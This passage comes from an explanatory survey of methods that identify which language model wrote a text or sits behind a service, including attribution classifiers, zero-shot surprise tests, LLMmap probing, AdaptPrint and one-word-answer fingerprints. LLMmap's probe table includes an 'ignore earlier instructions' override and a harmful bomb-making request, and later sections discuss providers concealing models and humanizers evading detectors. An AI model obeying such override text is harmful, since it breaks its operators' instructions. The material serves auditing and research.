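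A classifier can also misattribute texts from new versions of a listed family. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on texts from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, among others, and tested it on later versions up to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Overall accuracy was 84.3%, but ATLAS was strongly biased toward Claude, to which it attributed 32.5% of the newer Gemini texts and 13.7% of the newer GPT texts. These shares rose to 52.5% and 24.2% when the kind of writing changed too.

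ATLAS assigned more than 92% of Claude's texts to the right family, but its "Claude" label is much less reliable than that figure suggests. The test contained equal numbers of texts from all five families. Even if ATLAS had recognised every Claude text, at most 57% of the texts it labelled "Claude" in the harder test could have been Claude's, since $100/(100+52.5+24.2)\approx 0.57$.

Naming a family is more realistic than naming a version. *AICD Bench* (2026), a collection for detecting machine-written code, argues for family labels because keeping a separate signature for each model becomes unmanageable as models multiply. But a family label helps only if the true family is among the candidates.

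### Testing a single suspect without training

All of these methods learn from labelled examples, but a zero-shot test needs none because it uses the probabilities the suspected model assigns to the text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) describes one test for a fixed list of suspected models and another for a single suspected model.

Both rely on surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. For model $A$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the average surprise is

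$$s_A = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P_A(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

When the list of candidate models is fixed, the test computes this average for each one and picks the model with the lowest. This is the same as picking the model that assigns the whole text the highest probability.

With a single suspect there is nothing to compare $s_A$ with, so the test uses the surprise that $A$ should expect from its own writing. This is the entropy of $A$'s predictions, averaged over the text:

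$$h_A = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}P_A(v \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\ln P_A(v \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The test attributes the text to $A$ if $s_A$ and $h_A$ differ by no more than a chosen tolerance $\delta$.

Suppose $A$ gives "is" a probability of 70% and "was" 30% at some position. The surprise is 0.36 for "is" and 1.20 for "was", so the expected surprise is $0.7\times0.36+0.3\times1.20=0.61$. If $A$ wrote the text, the actual surprise is sometimes above 0.61 and sometimes below, and the differences average out to zero. A writer who chose "was" 60% of the time would produce an average surprise of 0.86, an excess of 0.25 that would not average out.

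The errors shrink quickly with length for the same reason that a fair coin rarely gives 60% heads in a long series. The chance of at least 60% heads is 38% in ten tosses, 3% in 100 and less than one in a billion in 1,000. Tokens depend on the ones before them, as coin tosses do not, so the standard result for coins does not apply directly. Radvand and colleagues got around this by showing that each difference averages to zero given everything that came before it, and that large differences are rare enough. They proved that, if $A$ wrote the text and $\delta$ is not very large, the chance of missing it is at most

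$$2\exp\left(-T\left(\frac{\delta}{c\ln V}\right)^2\right), \qquad c=\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\ln 2}\approx 8.2,$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Halving the tolerance therefore requires four times as much text for the same guarantee.

The guarantee is too loose to help with an ordinary essay. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a tolerance of 1, the formula requires about 41,000 tokens of text to bring the guaranteed miss rate down to 1%. The tests have much lower error rates in experiments, but those rates hold only under similar conditions.

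In one experiment, Radvand and colleagues tested 300-token passages from Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen, all of which were on the list. The false-positive rate never exceeded 2%. The test missed at most 4% of the texts from each model except Llama 3, for which it missed 14% of news articles and 10% of Wikipedia-style passages. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were the only closely related models on the list.

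In another test, they compared a single suspect model with human writing. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of human texts, the test caught at least 90% of the model's texts in eight of nine model-subject combinations. In the ninth, Qwen's Wikipedia-style passages, it caught 72%. Results usually levelled off after 20 to 30 tokens for news and stories and after 50 to 100 for factual passages, where people and models have fewer ways to say the same thing.

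### What the zero-shot tests assume

The tests need the suspected model's token probabilities. If the developer withholds them, an investigator can estimate them by having the model continue the text repeatedly from each position. In most settings, about 1,000 samples per position gave nearly the same results as the actual probabilities, but a 300-token passage would require about 300,000 samples.

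The probabilities also depend on the prompt. In the experiments, the prompt was the first 30 tokens of a human text, which stayed visible as the start of the passage. A found essay normally arrives without the instruction that produced it, so a model's own words can look too surprising to be its own, and the test will tend to miss them. A low temperature makes the text look too predictable instead.

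The test with a fixed list assumes that one of the candidates wrote the text. If none did, it still picks the candidate with the lowest surprise, and the proven error rates no longer apply. The test with a single suspect has no list, but it assumes that text from any other possible author would have a clearly different average surprise. Text from a close relative of $A$ may not. Because the test reduces the text to a single number, it may also fail to distinguish $A$ from a quite different source whose text happens to be about as predictable to $A$ as $A$'s own. The 1% false-positive rate above applies to human writers, so it does not show how often the test would attribute another model's text to $A$.

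The overlap between similar models also limits these tests. Radvand and colleagues studied a simplified case in which two models draw every token independently from fixed distributions. They proved that the two error rates of any test add up to at least $\frac{1}{2}e^{-TD}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $D$ is the average evidence per token. If $D$ is 0.001, the error rates add up to at least 30% for a text of 500 tokens.

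More texts from the same source can make up for weak evidence in each. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, tested whether most of a large set of code samples came from one suspected model. Their program, Anubis, groups the samples by the probability the model assigns them, then checks whether the groups are as large as they are for fresh samples from the model. It also compares the samples within each group. Anubis allows for some samples from other sources, because programmers test, reformat and trim generated code. With about 2,000 samples, it ranked sets containing mostly the model's code above sets containing little of it more than 90% of the time, provided the shares differed by at least 70 percentage points. The method would therefore be better suited to investigating a large code base than to settling a dispute over one file.

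### A detector that learned to separate the models

Model fingerprints are strong enough that a program can pick them up without being trained to. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, trained its detector without labels for the source model. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, its researchers Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) plotted the numbers that the detector computes internally for each document, and documents from the same model family formed clusters.

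To measure the effect, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those internal numbers and can add little knowledge of its own. They used 500 documents from each of six families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. The probe identified the right family for up to 91% of unseen documents, compared with 17% for guessing. The 91% is for the best layer of the network and the kinds of writing the detector was trained on, so accuracy is likely to be lower on other text.

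The ability to tell model families apart does not always emerge. It was weaker in version 3.2 of the detector than in version 3.1, although 3.2 was better at telling AI text from human text. A detector can evidently work well without separating model families. *Announcing AI Identification* (Emi, 2025) describes an earlier Pangram product that was designed to separate them.

Masrour and colleagues also examined text from ten "humanizers", services that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. The probe scored the rewritten text as more human than the original. But the rewritten text formed its own clusters, and another probe sorted human, AI and humanized text with 98% accuracy. Rewriting leaves traces too, but they may identify the rewriting service rather than the model that wrote the original.

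### What an attribution can support

A school's main question is usually whether the student wrote the essay, and naming a model does little to answer it. It can even mislead, because a classifier with no category for human writing will attribute an essay to a model even if the student wrote it alone. Even evidence of AI use needs other evidence to support it. Radvand and colleagues describe a New York case in which Turnitin's AI detector had given a student's text a score of 100%. The court annulled the misconduct finding because the university had not considered contrary evidence or given the student a proper hearing. Vanderbilt, Johns Hopkins and the University of Pittsburgh have switched that detector off.

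A teacher can reasonably respond to an attribution by asking for drafts or talking to the student, but the attribution should not decide the case. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) proposes that institutions compare detectors based on how many false accusations the institution will accept in order to miss less AI text. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common AI use is in the class.

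Detection software is already in use around the news industry. Pangram has agreements with the newsletter platform Substack and with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. A newsroom investigating a network of websites has many texts to test, but more texts, like repeated tests of one endpoint, remove only random errors. If a classifier attributes most of a new Gemini model's texts to Claude, testing more of them will make the wrong answer look more certain. A consistent result justifies asking the developer whether its records show the text, but it is weak evidence for naming the model in print. A watermark would be better evidence where there is one, and the Columbia Journalism Review reports that Anthropic now adds one to Claude's text.

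A court would need error rates measured on texts of the same kind and length, written by models of the same generation and edited to a similar degree. It would also need reason to believe that the true source was among the candidates. None of the experiments above provides all of this for a contested document. Ruling out a particular model requires fewer assumptions, because Radvand and colleagues' limit on missed texts holds whoever the other possible authors are. But it still requires the prompt, the sampling settings and the unedited text, so it is most useful when someone has kept a record of how the document was produced.

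## LLMmap: identifying a model with eight crafted questions

An investigator who can question a model knows their own prompt but cannot see how the application around the model is configured. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, may run on GPT or Llama, with a hidden system prompt and an unknown temperature. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) identified the model behind such applications from its replies to eight fixed questions. They named the method after Nmap, a security tool that identifies a computer's operating system by sending it unusual network messages and examining the responses. Auditors have since used LLMmap on resellers of model access.

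### What makes a good question

Different models should answer a good probe differently, while any one model should answer it in much the same way whatever its system prompt or temperature. Let $d$ measure how far apart two replies are, and let $M_{v,s}(q)$ be the reply of model $v$ to question $q$ under settings $s$. Then the average distance between models and the average distance within one model are

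$$B(q)=\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\,d\big(M_{v,s}(q),M_{v',s}(q)\big), \qquad W(q)=\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\,d\big(M_{v,s}(q),M_{v,s'}(q)\big),$$

and a good question has a large $B$ and a small $W$. "What is two plus two?" has a small $W$ but also a small $B$, because nearly every model answers "four". "Write a poem" has a large $B$, but $W$ is large too, because one model can write many different poems.

Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidate questions. They wrote some themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the others from their examples. They then used a greedy search to choose eight. They trained a separate classifier on the replies to each question and kept the question that gave the highest accuracy. Next they tried adding each remaining question, kept the best addition, and repeated this step until they had all eight. This takes about 370 training runs, whereas testing every possible set of eight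 would take more than 500 million. A greedy search can miss the best set, and they don't claim that theirs is optimal.

| | Question | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who created you? (with an instruction to ignore earlier instructions) | Identity |
| 2 | A request for bomb-making instructions | Harmful request |
| 3 | What is the size of your training dataset? | Facts about the model |
| 4 | True or false: climate change is a pressing global issue | Contested subject |
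| 5 | What's your data cutoff date? | Facts about the model |
| 6 | What model are you exactly? (with the same instruction) | Identity |
| 7 | A greeting in a mixture of French, English and Spanish | Malformed input |
| 8 | Is 9/11 real? (with the same instruction) | Contested subject |

Questions about a model's identity are useful even when the answers are false. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi, so the mistake helped to tell them apart. Models also often give made-up figures for the size of their training data, but the figures tend to differ between models. However, stored answers about identity go out of date, as Krishna and Jain's results show.

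Harmful requests work because developers train models to refuse them under any system prompt, which keeps $W$ small, while the wording of the refusal differs between models. Mixtral, unlike GPT-4o, tended to repeat the harmful task in its refusal. Questions on contested subjects also get fairly stable answers, which contain more evidence than refusals because they are longer. For the mixed greeting, one clue is the language of the reply.

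The instruction to ignore earlier instructions is meant to weaken the system prompt's influence. Adding it to "Who created you?" raised accuracy by 4%. It made little difference when added to harmful requests, which models refuse anyway.

A question that does badly alone may still be worth including, so the search scored questions in combination. Strings of random characters, for example, distinguished few models by themselves, but they can draw an unusual reply from a particular model that the other questions don't distinguish.

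### From eight replies to one signature

LLMmap converts the replies into a list of 384 numbers, which Pasquini and colleagues call a signature.

1. The investigator sends the eight questions and stores each one with its reply.
2. A ready-made embedding model turns each question and each reply into 1,024 numbers. LLMmap joins the two lists, so each question-reply pair becomes 2,048 numbers. Including the question helps when an investigator has reworded it.
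3. A trained layer reduces each pair to 384 numbers.
4. A small transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, combines the eight lists into one. It ignores the order of the questions.

The trainable part of LLMmap has about eight million weights and takes up about 30 megabytes, so it runs on an ordinary computer.

In the closed-set version, a final layer converts the signature into a score for each of 42 known models, and LLMmap names the model with the highest score. The open-set version has no such layer. It compares the signature $u$ with each stored signature $v$ by cosine similarity,

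$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}},$$

which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and falls as they diverge. The signatures (3, 4) and (4, 3), for instance, have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. LLMmap names the model whose stored signature is most similar.

Pasquini and colleagues trained the open-set version on pairs of reply sets. They adjusted the weights to bring two signatures closer together if they came from the same model under different settings, and to move them apart if they came from different models. This teaches the network to compare models in general, so an investigator can add a new one without retraining. The investigator asks the new model the eight questions under a range of settings, averages the resulting signatures and stores the average under the model's name.

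### Training for unknown settings

Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications by combining three kinds of setting. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1, along with a penalty on repeated words. They collected 60 system prompts, such as instructions for a banking adviser or a library assistant. They also simulated two prompting frameworks, with six templates for each: retrieval-augmented generation, which adds documents to the prompt, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step.

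The researchers divided each kind of setting in half, one half for training and the other for testing. The halves had no system prompts or framework templates in common, and the only sampling value they shared was temperature zero. The test therefore measures whether LLMmap recognises a known model in an application it has not seen. For each of the 42 models, the researchers drew 75 combinations of training settings, which gave 3,150 sets of eight replies.

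Pasquini and colleagues report a single accuracy of 95.3% across all settings, so the separate effects of system prompts, temperatures and frameworks are unknown. We can still work out a rough lower limit on accuracy for applications that used a framework. About 80% of the simulated applications used none, and even if LLMmap made no mistakes on those, it must have been right on at least about three quarters of the rest.

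### Accuracy on 42 models

Of the 42 models, three were from OpenAI, three were from Anthropic and 36 were open models, all from 2024 or earlier. The closed-set version identified the right model 95.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for guessing. Accuracy was about 90% with only the first three questions and levelled off after eight.

LLMmap was at least 90% accurate on 41 of the models, including two versions of Phi-3-medium that differ in how much text they can process at once. The exception was Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%. LLMmap mainly confused it with closely related models such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B, which Abacus.AI made by training Meta's model further.

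The open-set version was 91.1% accurate on models used in its training. In a more realistic test, Pasquini and colleagues left out one model at a time, trained on the other 41 and then added the missing model's signature to the database. Average accuracy fell to 81.3%. It was 81.7% on ten newer models that were used neither in training nor in choosing the questions, which is good evidence that the questions also work on models beyond the original 42. The five newer models with older relatives in the training set were no easier to identify (81.4%) than the five without (82.0%), perhaps because the relatives' signatures were also in the database and easy to confuse with the right one.

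These tests still require the right model to be in the database. No single similarity threshold reliably separated known from unknown models, so Pasquini and colleagues trained a second classifier on the pattern of distances to all the stored signatures, including their average and spread. It was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because roughly one answer in six is wrong, this check alone can't support an accusation of substitution.

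Further training can also change a model's signature. Pasquini and colleagues compared five models derived from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original. The closest was a version whose makers had removed its refusals and left most other behaviour alone. The most distant was a medical model whose answers had begun to name OpenAI as its developer. A larger test suggests that the eight questions do not identify a model's parent reliably. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the true parent first for only 5 of 22 derived models and in the top three for 11.

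### Can a provider hide its model?

A provider that knows what kinds of question LLMmap asks can alter its replies to them. When Pasquini and colleagues simulated this for identity questions and harmful requests, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. It returned to about its usual level when they replaced those questions with other kinds. A provider could alter its replies to more kinds of question, but that would also make them worse for ordinary customers.

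LLMmap can also identify models from ordinary questions. Pasquini and colleagues trained it on random everyday requests, such as recommending a film or calculating the area of a triangle. With up to 30 of these it reached about 90% accuracy, and a provider would have difficulty distinguishing them from normal use. They conclude that a useful model probably can't hide its identity completely, but they didn't test every way of changing a model's replies. Their experiments support only the claim that the concealment they tried was easy to get around.

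### How much does the choice of questions matter?

The everyday requests show that choosing questions carefully mainly reduces how many are needed. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025) measured this effect with LLMmap's classifier and a new pool of 50 questions written by Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tried different sets of questions and received a higher reward when a small set gave high accuracy. The three questions it chose identified the right model in 169 of 180 attempts (93.9%), compared with 148 (82.2%) for three random questions.

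The comparison is limited because it covered nine small models, did not vary the system prompt, and used only one random set, which may have been an unlucky draw. One model, SmolLM2, accounted for eight of the 21 extra successes.

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) made a broader comparison, using 94 models and questions that call for one-word answers. He chose questions greedily using half of each model's answers and scored them on the other half, so a set couldn't score well just by fitting the answers used to choose it. With two answers to each question, accuracy was 81.1% for ten selected questions and 67.5% for ten random ones. With 25 questions, the gap narrowed to about four points, at 97.1% and 92.7%.

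The choice of questions matters less than these gaps suggest. When Parikh swapped the two halves and repeated the search, the new list of ten shared only four questions with the first. Many questions evidently provide similar information, and small differences in the answers determine which ones the search picks.

The kind of question can matter more. Shao and colleagues' method, ZeroPrint, measures how a model's replies change when the wording of a question changes slightly. Its performance varied considerably depending on whether the questions came from programming tasks, question-answering collections or Wikipedia. Pasquini and colleagues found that eight questions selected from general requests did worse than eight selected from GPT-4o's suggestions, and that LLMmap's own eight did best.

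### Hide and Seek: one model writes the questions, another reads the replies

GPT-4o suggested its questions without feedback on how well they worked. *Hide and Seek* (Iourovitski, Sharma and Talwar, 2024) gave a language model that feedback. One model, the auditor, writes a prompt, and the system sends it to a small group of models, two of which are related or identical. A second model, the detective, reads the replies and tries to pick out that pair. The auditor then receives all the replies and the result of the guess, and writes a new prompt.

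The researchers used Alibaba's Qwen2-72B in both roles. They allowed up to ten rounds and didn't count the first three, which gave the auditor time to learn. The detective saw only the current replies, so the auditor couldn't pass it hints from earlier rounds.

The method found the right family 72% of the time. A line-up of five models has ten possible pairs, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. But the test covered only four families, with four or five trials listed for each. The detective failed to find the pair of Phi-2 models in all five trials, which Iourovitski and colleagues attribute to Phi-2's difficulty following the auditor's complicated instructions.

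The auditor did best with specific tasks with many constraints. One prompt asked for a 20-line poem in iambic pentameter with at least six metaphors and the words "forsooth" and "galliard". Poetry helped identify Gemma, and role-play helped identify Mistral. Such tasks leave a model many choices, which makes $B$ large, but probably makes $W$ large too. The trials didn't test whether the differences survive a change of system prompt, which is the main difficulty LLMmap addresses.

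*Hide and Seek* also performs a different task. Its detective identifies which two models in a line-up are related, so an investigator would have to include a known model to learn anything about an unknown model's name. However, the method needs no trained classifier or database.

### AdaptPrint: using the reply to make the next comparison

In AdaptPrint, Li and colleagues adapt the questions to the service being tested. They argue that a long system prompt can affect a reply more than the question does, so comparing the service's replies with replies collected elsewhere is unreliable. Their method therefore uses the service's own reply as the starting point for further comparisons.

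1. A helper model writes a realistic question suited to the service. For a shopping assistant, it described a couple with different tastes in coffee, limited counter space and two espresso machines to choose between. Li and colleagues avoid open-ended requests such as love poems, where $W$ is large, and simple factual questions, where $B$ is small.
2. AdaptPrint puts the same question to every candidate model and compares the replies with the service's.
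3. It cuts the service's reply at three points. At each one it asks every candidate to continue the text, then compares the continuation with what the service actually wrote. The first part of the reply gives the candidate much more context than the question alone.
4. The helper model writes a follow-up question about the reply. AdaptPrint sends the follow-up, together with the earlier exchange, to the service and the candidates and compares their answers.

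Each comparison gives equal weight to the cosine similarity of the replies' embeddings and the share of n-grams the replies have in common. The method picks the candidate with the highest total.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 system prompts. The table shows how often each method ranked the right model first among 27 candidates. The figure for a single opening question is the average over three such questions.

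| Method | Messages sent to the service | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 8 | 36.6% |
| AdaptPrint, step 2 only | 3 | 61.6% |
| AdaptPrint, steps 2 and 3 | 3 | 73.6% |
| AdaptPrint, all steps, one opening question | 2 | 61.6% |
| AdaptPrint, all steps, two opening questions | 4 | 75.5% |
| AdaptPrint, all steps, three opening questions | 6 | 80.6% |

With all its steps, AdaptPrint needed two messages to match the accuracy of direct comparison with three opening questions. Continuations added 12 percentage points without sending the service any more messages, because they reuse its earlier replies. Follow-up questions used instead of continuations added about as much (74.5%), but doubled the number of messages. Per message, AdaptPrint therefore gains most from using each reply more fully, and less from choosing the next question.

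The low figure for LLMmap overstates AdaptPrint's advantage. In this comparison, Li and colleagues built LLMmap's stored signatures under one general system prompt, whereas Pasquini and colleagues average over many. When Li and colleagues built the signatures from the other test prompts and limited the candidates to 12, LLMmap reached 57.4%, ZeroPrint 78.2% and AdaptPrint 87.0%. LLMmap's score is still well below the 81.3% it achieved on newly added models in its own evaluation. Some of the new system prompts were about ten times as long as those from LLMmap's collection, which may explain part of the drop.

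Filters also flagged LLMmap's questions more often than AdaptPrint's. A jailbreak detector flagged four of LLMmap's eight questions and none of 48 AdaptPrint questions. When Li and colleagues checked LLMmap's eight questions against all 18 services, a filter for off-topic requests flagged 133 of the 144 cases, compared with three of 54 AdaptPrint questions.

AdaptPrint shifts much of the querying from the service to the candidate models. Each opening question requires five requests to every candidate, or 405 requests for three questions and 27 candidates, although the average cost was only about $0.044 per service. The candidates must also be available during the test, whereas LLMmap can compare a service with the stored signature of a model its developer has since withdrawn.

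Accuracy also depends on the opening question. Li and colleagues tried three, which gave between 56.0% and 65.7% accuracy when used alone. Wordy models caused further errors because extra text lowers the share of n-grams in common. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 was the most affected. A measure that ignores the extra text identified it in 13 of 18 cases but cut accuracy across all models to 32.4%.

When the true model may not be among the candidates, AdaptPrint accepts the best match only if it beats the runner-up by a set margin. A larger margin rejects more unknown models but also more correct matches. The rule is likely to have trouble with related models. Two related candidates can both score well, causing AdaptPrint to reject a correct match. If the true model is missing and only one related model is a candidate, that candidate may beat the others by enough to be accepted. AdaptPrint also assumes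 that the same model answers the opening question and the follow-up, which may not hold if a service sends different requests to different models.

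## Identifying a model from one-word answers

LLMmap and AdaptPrint compare whole sentences, but one-word answers can be enough to identify a model if the investigator collects many of them. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times each for a random number between 1 and 100. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53 and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly 47, while GPT-4o's answers varied, mainly among 42, 37 and 57.

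Post-training causes much of this bias. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability of each number for 15 open models before and after post-training, and in all 15 the later version was further from an even spread. For numbers from 1 to 30, making the choice fair would have meant moving 13.5% of the probability in Google's Gemma 3 4B before post-training and 96.6% afterwards, when nearly all of it was on 17. High temperatures don't remove the bias either, as Coronado-Blázquez (2025) found in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*

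Some of these habits are common to most models, so they don't help tell models apart. Post-trained models avoid multiples of ten, and the favourite number between 1 and 10 was 7 in 28 of Ansari's 33 tests. With larger ranges, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tests. An investigator should therefore ask for a number up to 100 rather than 10.

### Measuring how far two models differ

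Bruckner compares two models' answers by Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance TRACE uses for its grids. Bruckner applies it to the share of each answer instead of the share in each cell.

Qwen3-Max answered 42 in every trial. Suppose Llama 3.3 answered 53 in 80% of trials and 42 in the other 20%. The average shares are 60% for 42 and 40% for 53. Comparing each model's shares with these averages gives $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.6)=0.37$ for Qwen3-Max and $\frac{1}{2}(0.8\log_2 2+0.2\log_2\frac{1}{3})=0.24$ for Llama 3.3, which add up to a divergence of 0.61. The divergence would be 1, the maximum, if Llama 3.3 never answered 42, and 0 if it always did.

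Bruckner applied this to 165 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosting companies. Each model was given ten tasks, such as naming a random number, letter, colour, animal or city, flipping a coin, or giving a favourite colour. Each task was in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, making 40 task-language pairs. Most models answered each pair 30 times at temperature 1, and the most expensive ones 15 times. The 326,047 replies cost about $34 in total.

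To simulate verification, Bruckner split each model's answers in half and used one half as the reference sample. The test accepts a claimed model if the divergence from the reference, averaged over the question-language pairs, is below a threshold. The median divergence was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

| Question-language pairs | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 40 |
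|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 23.3% | 13.2% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 7.3% |

An audit with eight pairs takes about 120 one-word answers. Even with all 40 pairs, the error rate is 7.3%, which means that about 12 of the 165 models were not matched to the other half of their own answers. A model that picked numbers truly at random would be the hardest to match, because two sets of 15 fair draws from 100 numbers have only about two numbers in common.

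The test was easier than an audit in two ways. Both halves of the data came from the same collection run, and the "substitutes" were all the other models, most of them unrelated to the claimed one. A dishonest provider would more plausibly substitute a cheaper related model, whose answers are likely to be closer to the claimed model's.

Models are harder to identify when the reference sample comes from another host. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that comparing a model with itself gives a smaller divergence than comparing two different models. It was 0.971 when both samples came from the same mix of hosts, but fell to 0.880 when the reference sample came from another host. The median divergence between hosts of the same model was 0.227. These between-host results are based on only 34 pairs of hosts. Some hosts may also have altered the model they served, in which case a large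 divergence correctly indicates the change.

### Forty everyday questions

Verification needs a threshold, but an investigator can identify a model by finding which one was most likely to give the observed answers. *Forty Questions* uses this approach. Parikh asked 94 models 96 everyday questions, such as "Name a smell" or "Name a poet", putting each question to each model eight times without a system prompt. Each question asked for only one word.

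A model's profile is the number of times it gave each answer. For a set of new answers, the score of model $m$ is

$$S_m=\sum_{(c,a)}\ln\frac{n_m(c,a)+0.1}{N_m(c)+0.1\,V_c},$$

where the sum runs over the new answers $a$ and their questions $c$. Here $n_m(c,a)$ is how often the profile contains that answer, $N_m(c)$ is the number of answers to the question in the profile, and $V_c$ is the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. The method names the model with the highest score. The 0.1 is a pseudocount, which keeps one unexpected answer from ruling out the right model altogether.

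Suppose model A answered "petrichor" six times in six, and model B never did. The two probabilities have the same denominator, so a new "petrichor" is $(6+0.1)/(0+0.1)=61$ times as likely from A as from B. The natural logarithm of 61 is 4.1, so A's score rises by 4.1 nats more than B's (nats are the unit for scores in natural logarithms). If both models had answered "lavender" six times in six, a new "lavender" would not change the difference between their scores.

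Parikh tested the method by setting aside two of each model's eight answers, building the profiles from the other six, and repeating this until every answer had been tested. Random guessing would be right 1.1% of the time.

| Questions | One answer each | Two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

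The total number of answers matters most. Asking 40 questions once each was only slightly more accurate than asking 20 questions twice each. Choosing the questions carefully helps most when there are very few of them. With two answers per question, five chosen questions gave 62.0% accuracy, compared with 38.8% for five random ones.

The answers in this test came from the same collection runs as the profiles. For a stricter test, Parikh questioned ten of the models through the hosting company DeepInfra, gave them random code names, and recorded the guesses before looking up which model each code name stood for. All ten guesses were right with the full set of questions, though with only ten models the true accuracy could be as low as 69%. With the best 20 questions, eight were right, and one of the two misses was almost a tie. DeepInfra also supplies OpenRouter and may have produced some of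 the reference answers, so the hosts were not fully separate.

A system prompt interferes more with identification. Parikh put 31 of the questions to 14 models under three conditions and compared the answers with all 94 profiles.

| Condition | 10 questions, twice | 20 questions, twice | 31 questions, twice | 31 questions, four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 66% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
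| "You are a helpful assistant." | 60% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." | 56% | 74% | 86% | 91% |

Adding one short sentence to the prompt lowered identification accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, and asking more questions recovered part of the loss. Both prompts are much milder than the instructions of a real customer-service chatbot, so the loss is probably larger for finished products.

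The 14 models' favourite answers changed little over time, matching those from weeks to three months earlier on 89% of questions. Favourites from two halves of a single day's answers matched on 84%, but the halves were smaller samples, which makes their favourites less certain. Comparing only favourites misses changes in a model's less common answers.

### Why likelihood does better than distance

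Parikh also used Jensen–Shannon divergence to identify the models from the same answers. With one answer to each of 40 questions, the likelihood score was 92% accurate and the divergence was 65% accurate. Counting how often the answers matched each model's most common answer was 76% accurate.

The difference comes from how the two measures treat rare answers. When a question has just one new answer, the divergence depends only on how often the profile contains that answer. It is 0 if the model always gave it, 0.65 if it gave it once in six, and 1 if it never did, so "once" is nearer to "never" than to "always". In the likelihood score, "once" is 2.4 nats better than "never" and only 1.7 nats worse than "always". The likelihood score's weighting is better, because an answer that a model gives occasionally and most others never give is strong evidence for that model.

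A divergence between two distributions also needs enough answers to estimate both. With two answers to each of the 40 questions, the divergence reached 84.6%, compared with 96.9% for the likelihood score. The disadvantage should be smaller in Bruckner's audits, which collect about 15 answers per question, though Parikh did not test that many.

### Identification despite widespread agreement

Language models tend to give similar answers, so it may seem surprising that one-word answers can identify them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests and compared the replies' embeddings. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Replies from the same model were also similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

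These figures exaggerate the agreement, because two replies to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas had similarity scores above 0.8. But pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

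One-word answers avoid the problem, since two words either match or don't. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put the same 96 questions to 105 models. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, whereas only 31% of American students in an earlier survey named an oak first. When asked for any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. On 28 of the 96 questions, at least 80% of the answers were the same. Even the exceptions were alike. When asked for a condiment, models that didn't say ketchup said mustard 91% of the time.

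Identification still works because each answer needs to supply only a little information. Picking one of 94 equally likely models takes $\log_2 94\approx 6.6$ bits, so 40 answers need to average only about a sixth of a bit each. "Name a tree" supplies almost none, but questions about reptiles, sounds and smells supply much more because no answer to them exceeded 30% in the census. The search for the best questions picked all three early.

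A model's unusual answers also tend to recur. In all eight attempts, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit, where most models named cheddar and apple. This repetition helps offset the difficulty of telling models apart when they give the same answers. Few models have a signature word, and 27 of the 105 never gave a unique answer. An investigator can identify such a model by its particular combination of answers that others also give.

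### Random digits and long sequences

A longer answer can contain more evidence than one word. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask models for short random strings, such as eight digits or 16 zeros and ones. Their method, IRIS, describes each string by 179 numbers, including how often each symbol occurs, which symbols follow each other and how long the runs are. A random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees, turns these numbers into a probability for each known model. IRIS then adds up the logarithms of each model's probabilities over several strings.

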